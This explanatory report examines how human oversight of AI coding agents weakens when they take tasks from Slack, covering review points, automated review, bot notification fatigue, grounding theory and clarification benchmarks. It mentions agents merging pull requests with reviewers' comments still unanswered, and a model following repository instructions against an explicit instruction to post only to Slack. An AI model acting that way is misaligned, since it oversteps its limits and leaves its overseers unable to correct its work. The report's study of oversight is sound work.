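# How human oversight weakens when AI coding agents take work from workplace chat

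## How does a chat message become a code change?

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits a codebase and runs commands with little step-by-step direction. Software teams can now give an agent work by mentioning it in Slack, a workplace chat program, much as they would ask a colleague. The agent works alone for a few minutes or for days, then proposes a change to the team's software. By then, the people in the conversation have usually moved on to other things.

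People could lose some control over the work that AI coding agents take from chat for two reasons. The agent works independently, to much the same degree wherever the request comes from. Chat requests are also short, and many people share a conversation. These two causes tend to occur together, which makes them easy to confuse.

### Repositories, pull requests and agents

A team keeps its software in a repository, which stores the files and a record of changes to them. Most teams do not let anyone edit the main version directly. A programmer makes changes on a branch, a separate line of work, and then opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes that others can comment on and approve. In code review, someone other than the author reads the proposed changes. Automated tests, known as continuous integration (CI), usually run at the same stage. If the reviewer approves and the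 tests pass, someone merges the pull request, which adds the changes to the main version. The changes may reach customers the same day.

Coding agents act as authors in this routine. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as a large language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to complete a given goal. Software around the model sends it the task description. The model's reply may contain a request to use a tool, for example to open a file, edit it or run the tests. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until a reply marks the task as complete.

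At one point in this loop, the software can show an approval prompt, which asks a person for permission before it uses a sensitive tool. These prompts are optional. Some developers approve every action by hand, while others turn the prompts off and look at the finished pull request. Older AI assistants didn't offer this choice because they only suggested the next line or block of code, which the programmer accepted or rejected.

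Agents of this kind became common products in the first half of 2025. Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub for the traces that agents leave in files and change records. They estimate that between 22% and 29% of the projects had adopted an agent by February 2026. This figure covers coding agents in general, because the traces do not show whether a request came from chat.

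### One request, from mention to result

Claude Tag is Anthropic's agent for Slack, in beta for business customers since 23 June 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works* describes the five steps that every session goes through.

A code change starts when someone in a channel, the requester, types @Claude and says what they want in the same message. Anyone in the channel can do this without setting anything up, because the agent uses its own accounts and permissions, not the requester's. An administrator sets these for each channel, and Anthropic calls this arrangement agent identity. The message and its replies form a thread, which becomes the record of the task.

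Anthropic then builds a sandbox, an isolated computing environment for that one thread. The agent copies the repository into the sandbox and edits the copy, so the main code stays unchanged while it experiments. The isolation is only partial, because the agent can also use any outside tools the administrator has connected to the channel.

The agent then reads the thread and the channel (within limits that matter once a thread grows long), divides the task into stages and ticks them off on a checklist in the thread. While it works, anyone in the channel can steer it, meaning change its task or approach, by replying in the thread, even if they didn't make the request and don't mention the agent again. In Anthropic's sample thread, a request goes out at 9:02, a colleague adds an instruction at 9:06, and the agent posts the finished answer at 9:08. Larger jobs can run for hours or days, according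 to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026). Editing or deleting a message does not withdraw it from the agent, so a person who changes their mind must say so in a new reply.

A coding task usually produces a draft pull request, which is marked as unfinished. The agent opens it under its own GitHub identity and posts the link in the thread. Anthropic's *Fix bugs* notes that it looks like any other pull request in the team's review queue. People in the channel can also open a read-only record of the session that includes each tool use.

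After that the session goes idle. Anthropic releases the sandbox, and files that existed only there are lost. The thread remains, along with anything the agent has already sent to the repository. A reply the next week would rebuild the sandbox and restart the loop, so a task has no built-in last step. Anthropic's *Good habits for working with Claude Tag* suggests that people put a tick emoji on threads they consider done.

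A schedule or an event in the repository can start a session without a new request. One of Anthropic's sample messages tells the agent to try to reproduce every bug report posted in a channel, and to open a draft pull request whenever it succeeds. Someone writes that instruction once, and the agent may still be following it months later on bugs that person has never heard of.

GitHub has offered a comparable service since October 2025. A person can mention @GitHub in a Slack thread and leave its Copilot agent to work in the background until a pull request is ready for review, according to GitHub's *Work with Copilot coding agent in Slack* (2025). Anthropic's earlier attempt followed that December, as Dataconomy reported in *Anthropic launches Claude Code in Slack* (2025). It stopped one step sooner than Claude Tag does. Anthropic's *Claude Code and Slack* describes the agent finishing by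 posting a link that a person can click to open the pull request. That small step put a human decision between the agent's work and the review queue.

GitHub's *Integrating Copilot cloud agent with Slack* describes two current rules that are stricter than Anthropic's. Only people with write access to the repository can start or steer the agent, although it still reads other people's messages. And because a pull request from a shared channel has no human author, GitHub by default requires one more approval than usual before anyone can merge it, if the repository already requires at least one.

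### How much code arrives this way

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's June 2026 launch announcement, which reported that an internal version of Claude Tag created 65% of the product team's code. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) asked whether that meant all of Anthropic. Cat Wu, who works on the company's coding products, answered that it meant the product engineering team and was a share of pull requests.

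The 65% is a share of pull requests, which can change a single word or a thousand lines, so it is hard to guess whether the agent's share of the code is higher or lower. Wu said that engineers still take their most complex tasks to Claude Code, the company's agent for individual programmers, which would leave Claude Tag with the smaller jobs. But Robbes and colleagues found that changes made with agents were larger than those that people wrote alone. The 65% also includes work that the agent began under standing instructions, and Anthropic has not said how much. The figure comes from a vendor whose own staff were using its own product, so it should not be read as typical. It does show that a team of professional programmers can route most of its changes through such a tool.

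Stripe, the payments company, has a similar system. According to Stripe's *Minions*, a typical run of its in-house agents starts with a Slack message, and the company merged more than a thousand of the agents' pull requests each week. Humans reviewed the code but wrote none of it. Stripe later put the weekly figure at over 1,300. Here too, the total includes pull requests from any runs that began outside Slack.

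Teams also have more products to choose from. In August 2026, Slack's owner, Salesforce (2026), listed agents from Anthropic, Cognition, GitHub, OpenAI and Vercel that teams could use in dedicated task channels, which Slack (2026) calls Slack Code.

### Where a person can step in

Oversight means that people with authority can know what an agent is doing, judge it, and correct or stop it in time. Someone might do so at six points between the first message and the running software. At each point, that person needs the right to act, enough information to act sensibly, and enough time. The rights described below are those people have in Claude Tag and in an ordinary repository.

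| Point | Who may act | What they need to know | When the chance passes |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Wording the request | Anyone in the channel | The result they want, and what it could disturb | When the message goes out |
| Answering the agent's questions | Anyone in the channel | What the requester meant | When the agent carries on |
| Steering | Anyone in the channel | What the agent is doing at that moment | When the agent finishes |
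| Reviewing | People whose approval the repository's rules accept | What the change does, what it was for, what else relies on the code | When someone merges |
| Merging | Anyone with merge rights | Whether every objection has an answer | At the merge |
| Undoing | Anyone who can change the main code | That something broke, and which change broke it | Before the damage spreads outside the code |

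At the top of the table, people have broad authority, but nobody has seen any code yet. Their authority narrows further down the table as their information improves. They have the most information when they undo a change, because the fault has already appeared, but by then it may be too late to help. For example, a programmer can restore the old code in minutes, but that does not recall an invoice that went out with the wrong amount.

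Approval prompts would give people many more chances to step in, one for each sensitive action. Wu remembered reading every prompt "extremely carefully" when Claude Code first came out, and often refusing. An agent cannot wait for approval of each command while its requester is busy elsewhere, so people's checks shift towards wording the request at the start and reviewing the result at the end. This shift comes from the agent working in the background, so it would also happen if the request had come through a web form.

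Anthropic warns users that the agent will run as many threads as they start, but their capacity to review the work will not grow to match. In response, teams have begun to use automated review, in which software, often another AI model, comments on a pull request or approves it. Wu said that a responsible engineer at Anthropic still reads the most critical changes to the core of Claude Code, but an AI reviewer increasingly handles the entire review for the outer layers. The team took more than six months to get that far, and Wu described the aim as "a world where humans don't need to be in the loop".

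People can also give up control of merging less deliberately. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks the agent to "babysit" a pull request until it merges. The agent may then merge it as soon as the approvals arrive, even if reviewers' comments are still unanswered. Anthropic suggests stating every condition for merging in the request, including the user's own final approval.

Even when people have the rights, information and time to oversee an agent, a particular person has to take on the job. The products do little to ensure that someone does. Anthropic encourages people to redirect or pick up threads that colleagues started, which lets anyone in the channel intervene but doesn't make anyone responsible for doing so.

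Oversight degrades when people at one of these points lack something they need, and would have had it if the same agent had received the same task by another route. If an agent writes bad code and a reviewer catches it, oversight has worked. Oversight can fail even when a change is harmless, if the one engineer who had doubts never learned that it was about to merge. A team that openly hands minor reviews to software also gives up some human oversight, but it is better off than a team that wrongly believes somebody is checking, because it knows what it gave up and can take it back.

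### The discount flag

Suppose an online shop's code contains a feature flag, a switch that turns some behaviour on or off without a rewrite. This one controls an old discount. On a Tuesday morning, in a channel that a dozen people follow, a product manager tags the agent and asks it to "get rid of" the old discount flag by Friday. An engineer replies that the flag should have gone long ago. A second engineer reacts to the product manager's message with a doubtful emoji but writes nothing. Nobody in the thread mentions that a billing job, a program that runs every night to work out what customers owe, still depends on the flag.

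The first engineer's reply agrees with an idea, since there is no code yet to approve. Anyone who scrolls past may mistake it for an approval.

### The same work as a ticket

Without a chat agent, the work might have begun as a ticket, an entry in the team's task-tracking system (GitHub calls it an "issue"). A good ticket has an assignee, who is responsible for the work; a scope, which defines what to change and what to leave alone; and acceptance criteria, the conditions the result must meet. For the discount flag, the assignee might be an engineer on the checkout team. The scope might cover the checkout pages and exclude billing until someone has confirmed that no customer still gets the discount. The criteria might require that a sample of old customers' invoices come out the same as before. Much of a ticket's value comes from having to write it, because whoever fills in the scope has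 to ask what else uses the flag.

A chat message has room for nearly all of this. Anthropic's *Best practices for using @Claude* recommends giving the agent inputs it can reach, a stated goal and a result that someone can check. The company's example bug-fix request takes two sentences to name the repository, ask for a draft pull request and define "done" as passing tests plus a link back to the thread. The request to "get rid of" the flag by Friday sets a deadline but gives nothing to measure the result against. Even the example's requirement of passing tests would protect the billing job only if one of the tests happened to cover it.

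The assignee is harder to replace. Administrators of Claude Tag can look up who requested each task, but the requester is often the wrong person to judge the result. A product manager, for example, may not know what the nightly billing job reads. Anthropic's sample instruction for bug channels comes closest to filling the assignee's role, since it has the agent tag the owner of the affected area, but someone has to think to add it.

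Many tickets consist of a title and half a sentence, with the criteria left blank and the work assigned to whoever happened to be free. Chat and tickets also overlap, since GitHub's agent can turn a Slack thread into issues with descriptions and assignees, and people can assign a vaguely worded issue directly to a coding agent. A hurried ticket may be little clearer than a hurried message, but anyone can see when its assignee field is empty, and a Slack thread has no such field.

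## What did studies of earlier bots in Slack and GitHub find?

Software teams had bots in their chat channels and pull requests long before coding agents arrived. Most of these bots followed a script or a narrow rule, such as posting in Slack when tests failed or opening a pull request when one of the project's libraries had a new version. They could not interpret a loosely worded request and write the code for it.

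Findings about what the earlier bots could not interpret therefore mostly don't apply to agents, but those about how people treat a steady flow of automated messages are more likely to hold. Even so, a coding agent's messages may deserve more attention than a script's did.

### Why teams put bots in Slack

When Slack was about two years old, Lin, Zagalsky and colleagues asked developers what they used it for (*Why Developers Are Slacking Off*, 2016). They advertised one survey in 30 public Slack teams and on Twitter, and got 53 responses. They emailed a second survey to 650 developers who had shown an interest in a toolkit for Slack bots, and got another 51.

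Respondents mostly used Slack to talk to their teams. Their bots mostly helped with building and releasing software, for example by reporting whether a build had worked. The second most common use of bots was managing tasks. One developer said that losing Slack would be "just like turning our lights off".

That remark is about the closest thing in the study to a finding on transparency. Lin and colleagues mention transparency only as a benefit that earlier research had credited to social media, and they left the problems developers have with Slack and its bots to later work. So the surveys don't show that Slack makes work more visible, or that it overloads people. The respondents were also volunteers who already liked the tool. Their motive for using bots in Slack probably does apply to coding agents, since a team that wants its build reports where it already talks will want its coding agent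 there too.

### A bot that handed out tasks

The closest precedent for giving an agent work in a channel is TaskBot, which Toxtli, Monroy-Hernández and Cranshaw (2018) describe in *Understanding Chatbot-mediated Task Management*. Nineteen people on eight Microsoft teams used it for a week. They created 88 tasks and marked 65 complete. The researchers had asked each person to create at least three tasks, so the total is weak evidence of how much people wanted such a bot.

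To assign a task, such as submitting a proposal, someone mentioned TaskBot and a colleague in the same channel message. TaskBot then privately asked the colleague when they expected to finish, checked in at that time, and told the requester once the colleague said the task was done. If the message named two people, both got the task. The researchers had also tried a version that asked each person in turn whether they could take the work, but dropped it.

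Participants objected most to the bot's reminders. A pilot version checked on every task twice a day, which people found too frequent. Even after the researchers changed this, five participants called the reminders invasive or annoying, and one complained that they "would appear at random times" and broke their concentration. On average, participants sent the bot 12 messages and received 54.

Subordinates also used TaskBot to assign tasks to their managers. These made up 35% of the tasks, while those managers assigned to subordinates made up 31%. Of the tasks subordinates assigned to managers, 83% were reminders about something already pending, compared with 47% of those managers assigned to subordinates. It may be easier to remind a manager through a bot than in person, though Toxtli and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

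They drew seven lessons for designers, and five of them concern assignment or follow-up.

| Lesson | What happened with TaskBot | Should it carry over to coding agents? |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Expect tasks to go up the hierarchy as well as down | Managers received about as many tasks as they gave | Probably, because it concerns the people |
| Recognise names | TaskBot missed the assignee if the sender left out the @ sign, which affected about 40% of users | Mostly not, because a language model can usually tell that "John" is a person |
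| Resolve vague deadlines | 29% of the dates and times were ambiguous | Partly, because the sender may not have settled on a deadline |
| Keep several tasks apart | "I'm done" did not identify which task was finished | Less so where each task has its own thread |
| Expect people to set tasks for themselves | Five users did, although the training covered only tasks for others | Yes, with little effect on oversight |

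The other two lessons were that a bot should cope with people who talk to it as if it were human, and that it should fail gracefully when it doesn't understand them. Language models have made both easier.

Coding agents differ from TaskBot in a way that matters more than any of these lessons. Every TaskBot task was assigned to a named person, and the bot followed up with that person until the work was done. A coding agent does the work in that person's place, and nobody has to set a deadline for checking it.

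### How bots become noise

People in GitHub projects complained about noise from bots, much as TaskBot's users did. For *Don't Disturb Me*, Wessel, Wiese and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 people who ran open-source projects, contributed to them or built bots for them. Twelve brought up noise, and the researchers built a theory around it.

According to the theory, noise starts with behaviour that annoys people. Eight interviewees complained that bots acted too often or at the wrong moment, five that their comments were too long, and four that bots did things nobody had asked for. Designers intended some of this behaviour, but some came from faults, as when a bot that closes inactive pull requests recovered from a failure and posted all the comments it had missed. Using several bots in one repository makes the noise worse, and one interviewee had dealt with 30. Whether a message counts as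 noise also depends on the reader, because a long explanation that helps a newcomer may irritate someone who has seen it many times.

All this leaves people with more information than they can handle. The overload disrupts their work, because they have to open each notification to find out whether a person or a bot sent it. It also disrupts their conversations, because bots post in the middle of discussions. One interviewee said that people "miss important comments from humans" as a result. The disrupted conversations are more worrying for oversight, since a missed comment could be a colleague's objection to the change.

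People respond by setting the bot to post less often, redesigning it, or no longer watching the repository. The last option is drastic because it also stops most notifications about what other people are doing there.

The same group, Wessel, Zaidman and colleagues, later asked 32 practitioners how they would reduce the noise. *Guidelines for Developing Bots for GitHub* reports their suggestions, which included a separate place for bot messages, a "mediator" bot that summarises the other bots' posts, and notifications that wait until the tests pass. Slack threads already provide something like the separate place, so a coding agent that stays in its thread should disturb the rest of the channel less than these bots disturbed pull requests.

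Ten of the interviewees checked the theory and agreed with it. However, the counts only show how many people raised each problem, and all of them were talking about GitHub. The theory should also apply to agents because it describes human attention. An agent can write shorter, better-targeted messages than a script, but a team may have many agents working at once, each with something to report.

### Trust, and how much autonomy people want

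In *An Empirical Study of Bots in Software Development*, Erlenhov, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and Leitner (2020) looked mainly at companies, interviewing 21 practitioners and surveying 111, of whom 60 had used bots. Nearly half of those 60 thought of a bot mainly as something to chat with. The main difficulty for people with this view was predicting what a bot would do in response to a sentence, and one interviewee wanted the bot to repeat its instructions back before it started. This check seems even more reasonable for an agent that may then work alone for hours.

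Trust mattered more to people whose bots acted on their own. Most were happy to let a bot restart a server or rerun a test, but many were wary of one that changed code. One interviewee would trust bots with most things if the project had thorough tests. Another wanted to set a risk level above which the bot would have to ask permission. Both conditions also apply to coding agents with little change.

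An interviewee whose team relied on mature bots described the opposite problem. The team had deliberately given certain jobs to bots instead of fully automating them, so that a person would judge each result. In practice, colleagues often "just assume what the bot says must be correct and move on". This is one person's account, but it may apply more to coding agents than to the bots of 2020, because an agent can explain a wrong change in fluent, confident prose.

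*Autonomy Is An Acquired Taste*, a 2023 experiment by Ghorbani, Cassee and colleagues, tested how much independence developers want bots to have. The researchers showed 56 people pairs of mock GitHub conversations. In two of the pairs, a bot offered a fix unprompted in one conversation and after a developer asked for it in the other. Of the 112 choices between these, 62 favored the bot that waited to be asked, 34 favored the one that acted unprompted, and 16 were neutral. Respondents who used GitHub more than once a month split about evenly.

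Students made up 61% of the sample, and only ten respondents named a bot they had worked with, so the result is weak evidence about professional teams. The experiment also measured what people like, which may differ from what keeps them in control. By this definition, most respondents preferred the kind of agent that starts when someone mentions it, and an agent that follows a standing instruction is the other kind. The experiment did not test how much an agent should decide for itself once it has started, which is the harder question now.

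### Pull requests that nobody picks up

For *Perception and Acceptance of an Autonomous Refactoring Bot* (2020), Wyrich, Hebig and colleagues placed a bot in a team of 11 software engineering students for 41 days. The bot tidied up code without changing what the code did, and opened 14 pull requests. The team accepted ten, rejected none and left four open, two of them deliberately, as reminders of a fault the bot had exposed.

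The students found the bot useful and said they judged its work no more harshly than each other's, but few of them felt responsible for reviewing it. Students who wanted a review could pester a teammate, which the bot could not do. In the interviews, the most common request by far was to put particular people in charge of the bot's pull requests. One student did not expect the problem to last, saying, "Later, in professional life, I am sure someone will take care of it."

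In *Bots Don't Mind Waiting, Do They?*, Wyrich, Ghit and colleagues (2021) analysed 20.6 million GitHub pull requests from 2019 and 2020, about a third of them from bots. Projects merged 72.53% of the pull requests from people but only 37.38% of those from bots. The average wait before a person merged a pull request was 14 minutes for human authors and 10.09 hours for bots. The average wait for any human response was 13 minutes for human authors and 12.3 hours for bots. The bots' changes were smaller on average, which should have made them quicker to deal with.

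The paper rates the practical difference as small despite these large gaps, because waiting times varied so much within each group. The comparison is also uneven, because most of the bots' pull requests updated dependencies, the outside libraries that a project relies on, while people's covered all sorts of work. Updates may be less urgent. Some bots also close their own pull requests once a newer version comes out, which lowers their merge rate even if nobody objected to the change.

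The percentages therefore should not carry over to coding agents, whose pull requests vary as widely as people's do and often begin with somebody's request. (Research since 2025 has measured agents' pull requests directly.) The ownership problem is more likely to carry over. Unlike the students' bot, a chat agent can tag a particular person in the thread, but that person still has to accept responsibility for the review.

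### Do people learn to ignore a bot?

Together, these studies suggest that oversight can fail when a bot posts often but its messages are rarely worth reading, because people stop reading them and eventually miss one that matters.

Erlenhov and colleagues report that bots can post so often that developers stop paying attention. One interviewee described a Slack bot that sent every message to a large group, though most members wanted only a few of them. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) describes "notification fatigue" with pull requests, in which developers receive so many automated updates that they ignore them all. The students who worked with the tidying bot said that, after a long run of harmless changes, it might propose something riskier that would get too light a review.

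Project records are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Developers merged only 32% of the pull requests from Greenkeeper, an early bot for updating dependencies. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) summarises later research, which found that many of Greenkeeper's notifications required attention but provided little value. A study by He and colleagues examined Dependabot, another bot that updates dependencies, in 1,823 projects. The median project had received 204 pull requests from it, and teams tended to adjust its settings to get fewer. But a developer may leave an update unmerged because the project doesn't need it, and a team that reduces the number of pull requests is managing the bot rather than ignoring it.

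However, He et al. cite a study in which developers merged 65.42% of Dependabot's security updates, most of them within a day. In He et al.'s own sample, security updates made up only 6.9% of what the bot sent. So people can apparently pick out the important messages among many others, at least sometimes.

There is good evidence that people tire of bots and say they tune them out. It is plausible that they miss something serious as a result, but this is an inference, because none of these studies tracked the same people as a bot's messages increased or tested whether people would notice an important message among trivial ones.

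Whether people notice an important message from a coding agent may depend largely on whether it looks different from the rest. GitHub shows project administrators a banner on Dependabot's security updates. But if the agent removing the discount flag stopped to ask whether the billing job still needed it, the question would appear in the same thread and under the same name as its routine progress updates.

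## What happens when the request is ambiguous?

The agent working on the discount flag will ask about the billing job only if it detects that it is missing information. If the product manager had walked over to an engineer's desk, the engineer might have asked "what, all of it?" and had an answer in seconds. In Slack, typing the question takes longer and the answer may take hours, so there is more reason to guess.

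### How people come to understand each other

Clark and Brennan (1991) argue in *Grounding in Communication* that people cannot work together without common ground, meaning the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share and know they share. People build it through grounding, in which one person says something and the other gives evidence of having understood, such as a nod, a paraphrase or a sensible next remark. The contribution is incomplete until the other person gives that evidence, even if the words were clear.

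Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* gives the example of Don and Michael, who arrange by email to meet at a restaurant. If Michael doesn't reply, Don can't yet treat the plan as settled, so he may telephone him. In the sample thread that Anthropic uses to explain Claude Tag, the coding agent restates the task in a sentence, which gives the requester a chance to object, but it starts work without waiting for a reply.

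Clark and Brennan list eight properties of a medium that affect how people establish that they understand each other. Face-to-face conversation has all of them except reviewability and revisability, and email has only those two. The right-hand column below shows how the list applies to a Slack thread.

| Property | What it means | Does a Slack thread have it? |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Copresence | People share the same surroundings | No |
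| Visibility | They can see each other | No, though emoji reactions replace a few facial expressions |
| Audibility | They can hear each other | No |
| Cotemporality | A message arrives as the sender produces it | No, it arrives whole, and people may read it hours later |
| Simultaneity | Both can send and receive at once | Barely, since nobody can frown halfway through a sentence |
| Sequentiality | Turns stay in order | Partly, because other replies can come between a question and its answer |
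| Reviewability | People can go back over what someone said | Yes |
| Revisability | The sender can change a message before others receive it | Yes |

When a medium lacks one of these properties, people check that they understand each other in other ways, which take different amounts of effort. A puzzled look takes almost none, but in Slack someone has to write the question, interrupt a colleague and wait, so people often don't raise small doubts.

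The theory has to be extended somewhat to cover a busy channel. *Seeing eye to eye* (2002) points out that researchers had studied grounding mainly in the laboratory, with two people talking face to face. A product manager who posts to a dozen people and an agent can't tell which of them have understood. But Slack keeps a written record, unlike a conversation at a desk.

### Writers expect too much of their readers

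In five experiments reported in *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005), Justin Kruger and colleagues found that email writers tended to overestimate how effectively they were communicating. In one comparison, people had to decide whether a message was sarcastic or sincere. They were right about 75% of the time when they heard it and about 50% when they read it, according to the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper. The readers did about as well as chance and were unaware of their mistakes.

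The researchers blame egocentrism, meaning that people find it hard to set aside their own point of view. The writer "hears" the sarcasm while typing and forgets that the reader can't. The British Psychological Society describes another of the experiments, in which some participants watched a video of a joke before emailing it. They were more likely than others to overestimate how funny the recipient would find it.

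In *The Closeness-Communication Bias*, Carter, Epley and colleagues (2011) found that people who used an ambiguous phrase overestimated how well they had been understood, more so with a friend or spouse than with a stranger. They suggest that people are less careful when talking to those they know. The same may be true of colleagues who have shared a channel for years.

None of these experiments involved chat or an agent, and the email studies were about tone, whereas misunderstandings of coding requests are more often about facts. The explanation probably still applies, because the product manager knows which discount is "the old one", so the phrase looks complete to them.

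### Four ways for a request to be unclear

The word "ambiguous" covers four problems, and a question to the requester does not solve all of them.

A request has a **missing detail** when it leaves out something the agent needs to know. The billing job is one example. Another is the request to "get rid of" the flag, which leaves open which of the flag's two behaviours should become permanent. An agent could remove the flag and give the discount to every customer or to none, and either change would match the request.

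An **unclear reference** is a phrase that could mean more than one thing. Suppose the shop has retired two discounts, one for students and one for returning customers. The team talked about the student discount on Monday, so everyone in the channel takes "the old discount flag" to mean that one. The agent finds both flags in the code, and the one for returning customers is older.

**Unclear force** means that the reader can't tell whether a sentence is an order, a suggestion or a joke. When the engineer says the flag should have gone long ago, that is probably agreement, but it could be a complaint about the team. If the engineer added "might as well delete the whole checkout while you're in there", colleagues would recognise a joke, but the agent treats replies in the thread as possible instructions and has to work this out from the text. The second engineer's doubtful emoji is even harder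 to interpret, because it could mean "stop" or only "good luck". Even people who know each other misread force in writing. *Missed Signals* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2006) quotes a psychologist called Kenny, whose staff took an email saying he would "really like" them at an event as "a commandment from on high". This was presumably due in part to his position.

**Conflicting instructions** may each be clear, but the agent can't follow them all. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which a model was told to post its results only to Slack but followed the repository's contribution instructions instead. More detail about either instruction won't resolve such a conflict, so the agent needs someone with the authority to choose between them.

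Of these problems, researchers have paid the least attention to whether a sentence is an instruction at all. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts ambiguities in programming tasks into ten types, including undefined terms, unstated edge cases and missing units, but none of the ten covers this problem. It is more typical of chat than of tickets, where every entry is presumably a request for work.

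### What the agent doesn't receive

A request can also be clear to everyone in the thread and unclear to the agent, because they have read different things.

If someone mentions Claude Tag partway into an existing thread, the agent receives at most the first 50 messages. Suppose an engineer warns in message 62 of the discount flag discussion that billing still depends on the flag, and the product manager writes "@Claude go ahead" in message 70. The agent gets the original proposal and the early enthusiasm, but not the warning.

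This cutoff can leave out corrections, which tend to come late in a discussion. Anthropic tells users that the most recent messages can fall outside the limit and advises them to "restate anything critical". The agent can also read the channel's history and search the workspace, so it may still find the warning if it has some reason to look. People in the thread have no obvious sign that it hasn't read all the messages they have. The 50 messages also exclude replies from other bots, so a bot's report of a failed billing test would be missing too.

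The limit doesn't affect an agent that someone mentions in the opening message, because the agent reads new replies as it works. But it doesn't receive later edits, so if someone changes "the old discount flag" to "the student discount flag", colleagues may see the new wording while the agent still works from the original.

Agents can also lose track of instructions they did receive. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained them to do better.

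### Do coding agents notice what is missing?

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, examined 100 real sessions between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction omitted requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added afterwards, 52% could have been inferred from the project.

Researchers usually test whether agents notice such gaps by removing information from a complete task and watching what the agent does. None of the experiments described here took place in Slack. An AI model normally played the user and answered immediately, so the agents had a much more attentive requester than they would in most channels.

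Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, started with 500 well-described bug reports and had a language model write a vaguer version of each. They then gave agents either the full or the vague version and told them they could ask questions if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the six models at judging when to ask, asked no questions on 44% of the vague reports and asked needlessly on 8% of the full ones. When the instructions stressed that questions were critical to success, it failed to ask on only 18% of the vague reports. Qwen 3 Coder, which was about as good as Claude at fixing bugs, never asked under any of the instructions. Llama 3.1 70B, when moderately encouraged to ask, did so on 95% of the reports that needed no question.

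In a separate test, the researchers required agents to ask questions, and the agents solved up to 74% more of the vague reports than they did without any contact with the user. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there, averaging about four questions per report. Qwen 3 Coder averaged six and got little more information. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that a user was unlikely to know, just as a product manager would be unlikely to know which function reads the flag.

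These models are now old, and their successors are far better programmers. But Fang and colleagues tested six models on 419 programming tasks with deliberate gaps and found that being good at coding did not make a model good at clarifying the task. Letting a model reason for longer improved its code but barely helped it spot ambiguities. The models also did much worse when a task had several gaps instead of one.

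Three experiments from 2026 show how much the missing information costs.

| Experiment and model | Success with full requirements | Success with gaps and someone to ask | Success with gaps and nobody to ask |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| *SWE-Clar*, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75% | 49% | 6% |
| *SWE-Clar*, GLM-5.3 Flash | 71% | 39% | 5% |
| *HiL-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6 (best of three tries) | 69% | 9% | Close to 0% |
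| *Instructions Are Evidence*, GPT-5.6-Sol | 64% | 11% | Not tested |

The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but how each experiment handled questions probably explains much of the gap between 49% and 9%.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built 100 tasks from real freelance jobs, each worth at least $4,000. Agents were told to clarify the important details before writing any code, and a simulated client who knew all the requirements answered every question. The strongest of nine models, GPT-6 Astra, delivered software that passed every test on 67% of the tasks. Asking questions works when an agent is told to ask and the other person knows the answers, but it recovered only 62% of the performance GPT-5.6 Luna lost when requirements were missing, and 52% of what GLM-5.3 Flash lost.

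*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) left the decision to the agent. Each of its 300 tasks contained three to five gaps: missing facts, ambiguous requests or contradictions. On the software tasks, the four models tested found between 24% and 36% of the gaps. The very low success rates overstate the agents' failures, because an agent had to resolve every gap in a task to pass. An agent with a one-in-three chance of finding each gap would find all four in a task about once in 81 attempts. A real project might still succeed after two wrong guesses out of four.

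In the same experiment, many gaps in the requests became visible only after the agent had started work. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the written request. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will therefore miss many gaps. This is troubling for chat, where the requester may be in a meeting and unable to answer by the time the agent finds the rest.

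In Liu and colleagues' study, the simulated user didn't know the missing requirements either. In their main example, a user whose checkout keeps timing out asks for a module that retries the payment. The records show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The agent has to discover this in the project. The success rates of eight leading models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower when they received the partial instruction instead of the full requirements. Writing a plan first didn't raise the success rate of any of the three models that tried it. In an audit of 100 failed attempts, 72 failed because the agent mishandled evidence it had or could have obtained. In 21 of those, the agent ran a test that showed the problem but still didn't fix it.

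The billing job is this last kind of problem. The product manager doesn't know about it, so even the most sensible question might get a confident "yes, go ahead". The agent would do better to search the code for everything that uses the flag and then ask someone who understands billing.

Better methods of asking questions may help. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) describes a multi-agent system that asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that this system still often missed necessary questions. CONTRA's own method searches broadly for possible questions, then filters out the unnecessary ones. On Fang and colleagues' tasks, it found more of the important questions than Claude Code did with the same underlying model.

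### An answer can come too late

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly an answer to a clarifying question loses its value. They removed a piece of information from a task and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps the agent would normally need.

On tasks using various online tools, agents without a clear goal succeeded at least once in three tries 40% of the time. Telling them the goal after 10% of the steps raised this to 78%, almost as high as if they had known from the start. Telling them after 30% of the steps raised it to only 50%, and after 70% it made no difference. Information about which data to use still helped somewhat until about halfway. On coding tasks, supplying a missing rule or limit after 90% of the steps still raised success from 56% to 68%, though supplying it early helped more.

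The same researchers let three models decide when to ask for clarification, over 300 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, typically at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The simulated user replied at once, but a person on Slack might not. An agent there could ask at the right moment, keep working, and get the answer too late for it to help much.

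### Reading a workplace's messages

Almost all of this evidence is about coding agents in general. SlackBench, from November 2026, is more directly relevant to chat because it tests whether agents can understand a team's Slack messages.

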